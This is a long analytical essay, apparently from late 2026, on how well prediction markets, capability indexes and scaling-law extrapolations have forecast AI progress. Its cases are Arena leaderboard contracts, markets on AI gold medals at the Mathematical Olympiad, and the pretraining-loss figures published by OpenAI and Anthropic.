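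| Apr 2026 | 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic 87% | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic 99% | Anthropic |

In these cases, the market's favorite never won when the current leader lost. The leader won in August 2025, when the market favored another company.

About three months before resolution, the market's average Brier score over the two contracts was 0.95. Giving the current leader 100 percent would have averaged 1.00, splitting the probability equally would have averaged 0.91, and a persistence forecast that gives the leader 67 percent would have averaged 0.76. The 67 percent comes from the same months, so that forecast benefits from hindsight. About one month before resolution, the market scored 1.20 in August 2025 and between 0.05 and 0.09 for June 2026, depending on Google's price. Giving the leader 86 percent would have scored 0.02 both times.

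These results probably make the market look worse than it is. The August and March prices are easy to find because they were newsworthy, while a month in which the favorite was at 90 percent and won rarely gets an article. A fair test would use Polymarket's complete price history to check every contract at exactly 30 and 90 days before it resolved.

Even that test could not settle much yet. If traders had picked the right company every time, at one month they would have beaten persistence in two cases and tied in twelve, and two wins out of two happen by luck one time in four. Persistence's true success rate is also uncertain, since 12 out of 14 is consistent with anything from about 57 to 98 percent. A few days can also change the results. Anthropic was first on 30 September 2026, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon had taken over by the following week, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜*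 (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. If Argon had arrived a week earlier, Google would probably have won in September, and persistence would have missed that month instead of October.

Unlike persistence, prices include an estimate of how likely a challenger is to take the lead. In March 2026, traders thought there was an 89 percent chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by the end of June, and a 28 percent chance that OpenAI would be first on Arena at that point. If OpenAI needed GPT-5.5 to win, those prices imply about a 31 percent chance that the new model would take the lead if released. By 26 May, OpenAI's price had dropped to 2 percent. The March estimate is useful if it is accurate, but one outcome is not enough to tell.

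Longer contracts do not look more accurate so far. Lance! reports that on 14 August 2026, Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of the year had Claude at 66.2 percent, ChatGPT at 14.5 percent and Grok at 9.4 percent. That left about 10 percent for everyone else, including Google, which took the lead less than two months later. By 24 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was the favorite in Kalshi's December market.

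In the last week of a contract, prices above 95 percent have been right, but so has the leaderboard. Prices can also still be noisy. With five days left in the April contract, Anthropic's price fell from 89 to 77 cents within an hour and was back at 89 five hours later. At 77 cents, the price implied about twice the risk of an upset.

### Computing power and capability indexes

A simple forecast based on inputs would pick the company with the most computing power. Google has owned far more than Anthropic, which rents much of what it uses, partly from Google. Always picking Google would have been right for the first 7 of the 15 months, until January 2026, and wrong for the next eight. Computing power changes too slowly to explain why the lead changed in February and again in October.

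Capability indexes are closer to what Arena measures, but they often have a different leader. In August 2025, OpenAI led the ECI, but the contract resolved to Google. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines benchmark scores much as the ECI does. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon was first on that index at the end of October 2026, with 59 points. Google also won that month's contract. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Traders still gave Google a 97 percent chance of winning the Arena contract, and Google was still ahead the day before the check.

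An index also comes too late to help. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI can test a model only once they have access to it, usually around its release, and by then Arena often has a score too. Forecasting the winner three months ahead requires knowing which models are coming and how much voters will like them. Inputs may help predict how capable a company's next model will be, but the gap that decides the contract is often only a few points.

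With only two changes of leader in 14 months, collecting enough cases for an encompassing test would take nearly 12 years.

### What the votes reward

Critics of Arena say that voters reward style over substance and that companies can train models to win votes. Their best example is from April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. It ranked second, but the version people could download ranked far lower.

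Private testing gives companies another advantage. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a margin of error of plus or minus eight points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about six points too high by luck alone, which is two thirds of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. This error disappears if Arena collects enough new votes after the release, but a variant that voters really do prefer will keep its advantage, whether or not it is better at anything else.

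Sacra presents Arena's defense, which is that paying customers go through the same voting process as everyone else, voters do not know which model they are judging, and Arena would lose its business if people stopped trusting the ranking. This is a good answer to the charge that companies can buy a rank, but not to the charge that they can train for one, because honest votes can still favor a model built to win them. Style control is the better reply to that second charge, and Arena also tightened its submission rules after the Llama episode. But the monthly contracts use the ranking with style control off, so they reward the training for votes that critics object to.

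The votes also have merit as they are, because people's preferences are a large part of what makes a chatbot useful, and benchmarks miss much of this. But preferences depend on who votes and what they ask. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a rival ranking by human votes, placed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's small Gemini 3 Flash joint first in early 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro third. Kalshi's December and January contracts had both resolved in favor of Gemini 3 Pro.

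A model's rank also differs between Arena's own leaderboards. In the last week of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for building websites and eighth for text, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

### Rank and the rate of progress

Because rank is relative, it can stay the same while AI improves. The "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.6 was Kalshi's winner every month from March to June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April (DeFi Rate, *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*, 2026) and Claude Opus 4.8 at the end of May, but neither was in first place at the end of those months.

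The scores themselves are not much more informative. In ITHome's November ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. Arena's voters had no clear preference between a model from February and one that had just taken first place on a major benchmark index, probably because most people ask questions that the older model already answers well.

The top score without style control rose from 1,471 in August 2025 to 1,539 in November 2026. If the scale has stayed the same, the later leader would win about 60 percent of votes against the earlier one. Forecasting even this rough measure would require a contract on the score instead of the rank. Polymarket has one for the end of 2026, but Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows only $95,000 in total trading.

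## Markets on an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

Contracts on exam results should be better indicators of capability than contracts on a company's leaderboard rank, which also depends on how its rivals perform. The best-known example concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The organizers award gold to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so the number of points needed changes from year to year.

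Google's specialized math systems scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, but took two to three days. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold, within the students' time limits. No AI system had reached gold before, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025).

A year later, The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported perfect scores of 42 by two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. IMO graders marked both, and only 7 of the 666 students matched that score. The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents graded those answers. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the coding software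 company Cline reported a retest in which an OpenAI model scored 42 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 only 35.

### Manifold's price before the 2025 contest

The clearest forecast of the 2025 result came from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* paid out if an AI earned a gold-medal score on that year's problems, within the students' time limits and without the internet. Someone had to report the result by 20 August, but the company behind the AI did not have to publish the model or enter it for a prize.

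| Date in 2025 | Traders so far | Price of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 52 | 77% |
| Between January and May | 142 | 69% |
| 24 May | 206 | 51% |
| 1 July | 294 | 44% |
| 9 July | 318 | 38% |
| Between 9 and 19 July | 329 | 43% |

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July. The last price in the table comes from an undated copy of the page, which we can place after 9 July from the number of traders it lists. A much larger Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, with about 2,900 traders, stood at 45 percent on 12 July. Traders therefore thought gold slightly less likely than not in the last days before the announcement.

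A price of 43 percent has a Brier score of 0.32 when the event happens, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. January's price of 77 percent would have scored 0.05. The forecast got worse as the contest approached, even though the number of traders grew sixfold.

The comments on Manifold's page suggest why the price fell. In March, researchers had tested leading language models on the proof problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the American contest that helps select the country's IMO team, and the models had scored less than 5 percent. One trader guessed that many people proposing IMO problems would try them on a language model first and tweak them until the model failed. Another bet on No after hearing the mathematician Terence Tao on a podcast, thinking that Tao might have inside information.

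Insiders probably had little information to trade on. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the result used recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers at the company. Unlike a launch date, the score could not be known before the students sat the exam in mid-July.

Earlier forecasts had been further off. In February 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of gold by 2025 at below 8 percent and above 16 percent, respectively. In a tournament that year, superforecasters gave 2.3 percent and AI experts 8.6 percent. According to a series that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, and then to 2028 and 2026. Forecasters kept moving the date earlier, which suggests that they were underestimating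 the pace of progress each time.

### What past scores would have predicted

The simplest forecast for 2025 would have been that AI would again score 28 points, as Google's systems did in 2024. Christiano estimated that solving the kinds of problem AI had solved that year would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. As a forecast for 2025, even that range is on the high side, because Google's systems had needed far more time than the students get.

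Scores on proof problems were low but rising fast. In early April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 percent on the same USAMO problems on which other models had scored less than 5 percent a few weeks earlier. In May, Google reported that an enhanced version, Deep Think, had solved one of the harder problems. A forecaster who considered only the current scores would have bet on No, but the trend might have led others to bet on Yes. Some of the best models on sale were still far below gold level in July, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9 percent on the IMO problems.

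A trend in a different measure came closer. The evaluation organization METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that extending this trend would have predicted the 2025 result. The IMO allows an average of 90 minutes per problem, and METR's trend reached tasks of about that length in mid-2025.

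But a model with an independent 50 percent chance on each problem would solve at least five out of six, enough for gold, only 11 percent of the time. To have an even chance of gold, it would need a chance of about 74 percent on each problem. METR also measured mostly software tasks, and the argument from its trend appeared after the result. The trend was a good reason to expect that AI would soon solve typical IMO problems, but not to be confident about a medal in 2025.

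Manifold's 43 percent was therefore better than a forecast that assumed no progress since 2024. Whether it beat a forecast based on trends depends on which trend the forecaster would have chosen before the result was known.

### Two prize sites and a worthless Yes share

Polymarket's contract on the 2025 medal had $1 million in volume, from 7,740 transactions by 929 traders. Under the first sentence of its rules, a Yes share would pay out if "any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by 31 December. But a Yes share sold for 0.1 cents in the last trades recorded in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, long after OpenAI and Google had reached the gold threshold.

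The next sentences of the rules explain the price. They named two resolution sources, the websites of the IMO Grand Challenge and of the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and promised payment if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Both competitions had requirements beyond a high score:

- The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by AI researchers, required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest.
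- The AIMO Prize offers $5 million to the first model that enters an approved competition and performs at IMO gold standard. XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds it, wants the winning model to be publicly shared.

OpenAI had used an experimental model and did not plan to release anything as good at math for several months. Google planned to give its model to selected testers and then to paying subscribers. Neither company had published its model as the Grand Challenge required or entered it for the AIMO Prize, so there was no winner to announce on either website.

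When Yudkowsky and Christiano were settling the terms of their bet in 2022, Yudkowsky objected that the open-source requirement could make the answer No even if the technical ability existed. The larger Manifold market, which grew out of that exchange, instead resolves Yes if either of them acknowledges that an AI has succeeded.

Kalshi's contract *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had the same weakness. It offered Yes at 30 cents in about April 2025, after $88,019 of trading, and named the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets as the sources for verifying the outcome. That spring, a commenter on Manifold wrote that real-money markets were near 30 percent when Manifold was near 70. Another user replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI.

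A trader who tried to profit from the gap by betting on both sites would have lost both bets. Suppose the trader could have bought Yes on Polymarket for 30 cents and No on Manifold for the equivalent of 30 cents. The pair would have cost 60 cents and seemed certain to pay a dollar, but Polymarket resolved to No and Manifold resolved to Yes.

Manifold's users separated the questions more carefully. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to No on 29 July, while *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved to Yes for mathematics. Manifold had also tried a version of its larger market with cash prizes, but cancelled it because, according to a reply in the site's comments, the resolution criteria were not good enough.

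### The 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a contract on the 2026 medal in November 2025, with new dates but the same two prize sites. The price of Yes rose through the spring. Orrery's *The market moved* gave it as 73 cents on 18 May, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* gave it as 82 cents on 12 June. Only 99 people had traded by then, for a total of about $6,000, and some trades were for less than a dollar.

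Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores in July. By 23 August, the price on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* had fallen sharply. The page showed 15 percent at the top and 22 percent in the text below.

According to that text, the price was low because no AI had formally entered the contest, which is open only to students under 20. A more direct explanation is that the rules tie payment to the two prize sites, and neither had shown a winner. The same page described a price of 22 cents as a 22 percent chance "that this event will occur". A reader who took this as a forecast of capability would have thought that AI would probably miss gold in 2026, even though two systems had answered every question correctly a month earlier.

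### Separating the payout from the feat

A contract's price combines the chance of the feat with the chance that the exchange will pay for it:

P(pays) = P(feat) × P(pays given feat) + P(pays without the feat)

The last term is usually small. Here, it would cover the case where an open model won the AIMO Prize in another approved competition in a year when no AI reached gold on the IMO's own problems.

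After the feat has happened, P(feat) is 1 and the last term is 0, so the price equals P(pays given feat), which was between 15 and 22 percent in August 2026. In June, the price was 82 cents. Without the last term, P(pays given feat) must have been at least 82 percent then, and higher if traders had any doubt that an AI would reach gold. The whole fall in the price therefore came from a change in traders' views about the payout, while the evidence on capability was getting stronger.

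The June price was hard to justify, because traders could have looked up what happened to the 2025 contract. Someone who did could have bought No at 18 cents. But a trader who corrected the price could not have earned much, because the order book had only $1,596 available, according to Struct.

The formula also shows how little a strict contract reveals about capability before the event. Suppose Yes costs 30 cents, as on Kalshi in spring 2025, and the contract can't pay without the feat:

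| P(pays given feat) | Implied P(feat) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 43% | 70% |
| 30% | 100% |

A price of 30 cents is thus consistent with any chance of gold from 30 to 100 percent. The row with 70 percent matches Manifold's price at the time, so the two markets did not necessarily disagree about AI. Their prices would have been consistent if real-money traders thought a gold medal had a 43 percent chance of triggering a payout.

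A contract with a looser rule, such as Manifold's, gives the best estimate of P(feat). To estimate the other factor, a forecaster has to read what each named source requires and check how earlier contracts with the same rule resolved. A market on the requirement itself can help, but it can be just as wrong. At one point, Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won*, with only 21 traders, gave a 52 percent chance of a win before 2026.

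If the 2025 contract traded at 30 cents, that price would have a Brier score of 0.09 against the contract's No resolution, but 0.49 against the actual result, because AI did reach gold. A study that takes outcomes from Polymarket's records would count the price as a good forecast and record 2025 as a year in which AI did not reach gold.

### How much the 2025 medal revealed

Even a contract on the right feat might have been a poor indicator of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the year's problems gave AI almost no chance to show anything new. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". OpenAI's and Google's models solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and neither solved the sixth, rated 50.

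AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof, a 2024 Google system, had solved an IMO problem rated 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already on sale, solved the problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries and had it choose among 32 answers each time. The result therefore placed AI's ability between medium and brutal difficulty, a range that already included the earlier systems.

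Epoch AI also read the proofs and found that the models had mostly taken the obvious approach. On the easiest problem, the models needed paragraphs of algebra to conclude that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same figure, which a student can simply see.

The gold threshold also added an element of chance. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, posted before the contest, warned that medals are a fickle metric because the score needed for gold depends only on how the students do. In 2025, solving every problem except the hardest gave exactly 35 points, the minimum for gold. If a grader had taken off a single point for a gap in a proof, the model would have missed gold with almost the same performance.

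Mowshowitz disagrees about the result's importance, mainly because of how the companies achieved it. AlphaProof was a specialized system that wrote proofs in a formal language, which a computer can check. The 2025 systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose without tools, and OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Training a model to write such proofs is difficult because no program can reliably grade them. If the new methods worked for these proofs, they might also work for other tasks whose results are hard to check.

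The other main objection concerns reliability, and Epoch AI concedes much of it. Each company submitted one answer per problem, and all ten answers to the first five problems earned full marks. If a model had a 50 percent chance of writing a flawless proof for each problem, ten out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. At 90 percent, it would happen about a third of the time. These odds assume that the answers were independent and that the companies would also have announced failures. Tao warned that a team can try many solutions and submit only the best, or quietly withdraw if it does badly.

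The models of March 2025 could hardly write a complete proof, while those of July wrote five in a row. That is a large gain in capability for anyone who wants to use AI for mathematics, even though Epoch AI seems right that the medal did not show AI solving harder problems than before. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, admitted soon after the announcement that the improvement in proofs came sooner than expected.

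In 2022, Christiano gave separate forecasts of 8 percent for AI winning gold and 4 percent for it solving the hardest problem. In 2025, AI won gold but failed to solve the hardest problem. The perfect scores of 2026 are better evidence of new ability because they required solving every problem. The 2026 exam also seems to have been about as hard for the top students, since seven got full marks, compared with five the year before. However, a contract on gold would pay the same for 42 points as for 35.

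## Pretraining loss in 2026 and forecasts made from compute

Olympiad medals and leaderboard ranks describe finished models, but forecasters who start from inputs such as compute usually predict the result of an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. They measure that result by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69. Developers then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for good answers. Pretraining loss does not include the gains from this later training.

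### A forecast from the scaling law

The best argument for forecasting from inputs is that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

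Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or 1.937. With four times the computing power, a developer could double both the parameters and the tokens. The last two terms would then shrink to 0.0660 and 0.1344, and the loss would fall by 0.046 to 1.890. Another fourfold increase would lower it by only 0.038. The equation therefore predicts smaller improvements each year even if computing power grows by the same factor every year.

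The published constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart and found that these constants fitted it poorly. With the paper's own constants, the same fourfold increase lowers the loss by 0.034, about a quarter less than with the published ones.

Forecasters account for better methods by using effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds methods that reach the same loss with half the computing power, its effective compute quadruples. The forecast is again that loss falls by 0.046.

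### From loss to capability

A forecast of loss has to be translated into a measure people care about, such as benchmark scores. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) tested this for Epoch AI by extrapolating benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in training compute. The forecasts were off by 6 percentage points for the average score on a large set of tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because the surprises on single tasks partly cancel out, which is one reason to prefer a composite such as the ECI.

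Epoch AI builds the ECI much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The number s describes how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent, and one 20 points above scores 88 percent. Epoch AI picks the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By late 2026 the best model was at 173, and GPT-5 had dropped from first place to 71st, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page.

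*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A gain from 130 to 140 may not represent as much progress as a gain from 140 to 150, so a claim that the ECI is rising "twice as fast" depends partly on the choice of scale.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures next to scores on AECI, its internal version of the index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argued that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for limits on AI development. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the values, some of which appear below. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models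 from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

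OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because OpenAI trained it to reason at length. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse, so a forecaster who ranked the models by loss would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 above o3.

Loss tracked AECI much more closely within one company in one year. Across the seven Claude models from June to November 2026 with figures for both, loss accounts for about 90 percent of the variance in AECI, and a loss lower by 0.01 goes with about 5.6 more points. Some of this fit may arise only because everything improves over time, an objection Mowshowitz raises about OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A comparison within a single month supports the objection. In August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with a loss of 0.248, and had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238.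 Based on the fit, the unreleased model should have led by more than five points, but it led by only 1.2.

### What outsiders can learn about the inputs

Estimates of training compute usually rely on indirect evidence. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 95 days, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^25 operations if the chips averaged a third of that speed, 1.6 × 10^25 at a quarter, and 2.9 × 10^25 at 45 percent.

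An error of that size hardly matters if each generation uses a hundred times more compute than the last, as GPT models did until GPT-4. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less compute than GPT-4.5. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them far fewer. Some of these models were the most capable available when they came out. They used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained four years earlier.

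McCandlish said that people often overestimate these numbers. A forecaster who assumed that better models need much bigger training runs would have been right that Anthropic's models would improve but wrong about the size of its training runs. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic still needs enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic training data and RL, but the size of one training run no longer shows how good the model will be.

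The best public evidence on training data growth comes from openly released models. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, which was a large training set at the time, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. This implies that training sets grew roughly threefold a year, though the comparison is not adjusted for data quality or repetition.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary most. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis by researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University, compared the losses of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 5.3.

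The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates catch-up algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year. It takes a score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through their compute over time. It then averages the slopes for different scores. This measures how quickly the compute needed to match a rival's result falls, and matching a result is usually easier than achieving it first. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the estimates for single scores ran from 1.2 to over 19,000 times a year, and into the trillions and beyond if the analysis included xAI's Grok 4. With a spread that wide, the average depends heavily on which scores the analyst trusts.

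Suppose a developer of a model like Chinchilla kept the same chips for another year and improved only its methods. By the equation above, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain would lower the loss by 0.035, and a 60-fold gain would lower it by 0.113. The forecast reduction in loss therefore varies by a factor of about three, even without the uncertainty about how many chips the developer will buy.

| Input | Estimate | When outsiders learn it |
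|---|---|---|
| Computing power per training run | Under 10^26 operations for most 2026 Claude models | After release, often by inference from leaks |
| Training data | About 3 times more a year, from openly released models | At release for open models, perhaps never for others |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3) for a given loss; 16 to 60 times for catching up | A year or more later |

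### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for Astra.

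Almost all of the improvement in pretraining loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

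A forecaster extending the old line from February to November would have expected the loss to fall by 0.017. According to METR's second line, it fell by 0.117. The difference of 0.10 equals about four and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. The scaling law alone would have been no more accurate, because it predicts a gradual slowdown when effective compute grows steadily.

### How far to trust the sevenfold figure

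The second line covers only nine months of releases, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks this is unlikely.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the published losses may not be corrected for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to guess, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token. If the new tokens held 5 percent more code, for example, the change would have added about 0.045 to the loss and hidden two years of progress at the old pace. Correcting for it would raise the early rate to about 0.036 a year and cut the speed-up from seven times to a little over four. The tokenizer change could not explain the fall in 2026, because it came long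 before.

Microsoft has since tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between companies are therefore possible, at least when one shares its test set with the other.

Anthropic's figures are the better check because they come from different data and a different company. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.022 a year for released models, or 0.043 if the unreleased November model is included. Progress was 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast as before. These rates depend on a few endpoints, but neither speedup is close to a factor of seven. Most of the jump in METR's chart seems specific to OpenAI.

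It is also hard to tell how large an advance the fall in OpenAI's loss represents, because OpenAI does not know the floor for its test set (the equivalent of E in the scaling law). The closer the loss is to the floor, the more effective compute it takes to lower it by a given amount. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as slowly as in DeepMind's equation, going from 0.88 to 0.76 takes about 12 times the effective compute when the floor is 0.5, and more than 1,000 times when it is 0.7.

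### Why OpenAI's loss fell

OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argues that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research and then used its existing computing power for a series of larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for a training run of three to four months.

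The smaller change at Anthropic fits this explanation well. If AI research assistants or a widely known discovery had caused most of the jump, Anthropic's loss should have fallen much faster too.

Automation may still explain part of the general speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities since October 2025 had advanced about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's work on AI research had probably caused most of this. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the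 same in late 2025. A single speed-up at each company does not show that the industry keeps accelerating.

That argument also helps explain why the ECI shows no sevenfold jump in 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss changed little while its models became far more capable, so most of the gain came from later training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures, including the ECI, sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. RL had probably helped less on that benchmark. When pretraining improved again in 2026, it added to a trend that was already steep.

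METR proposed a related explanation in a research note of 5 December, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains more from a long chain of reasoning would do better on benchmarks with no change in loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual reports.

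### Early signs, and what prices could have contained

In autumn 2025, when many commentators thought scaling was finished, Epoch AI's researchers expected pretraining to pick up, with GPT-6 using more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 of them. The researchers reasoned that OpenAI could not spare that many while also serving customers and running experiments, but that the shortage would ease as new data centers opened.

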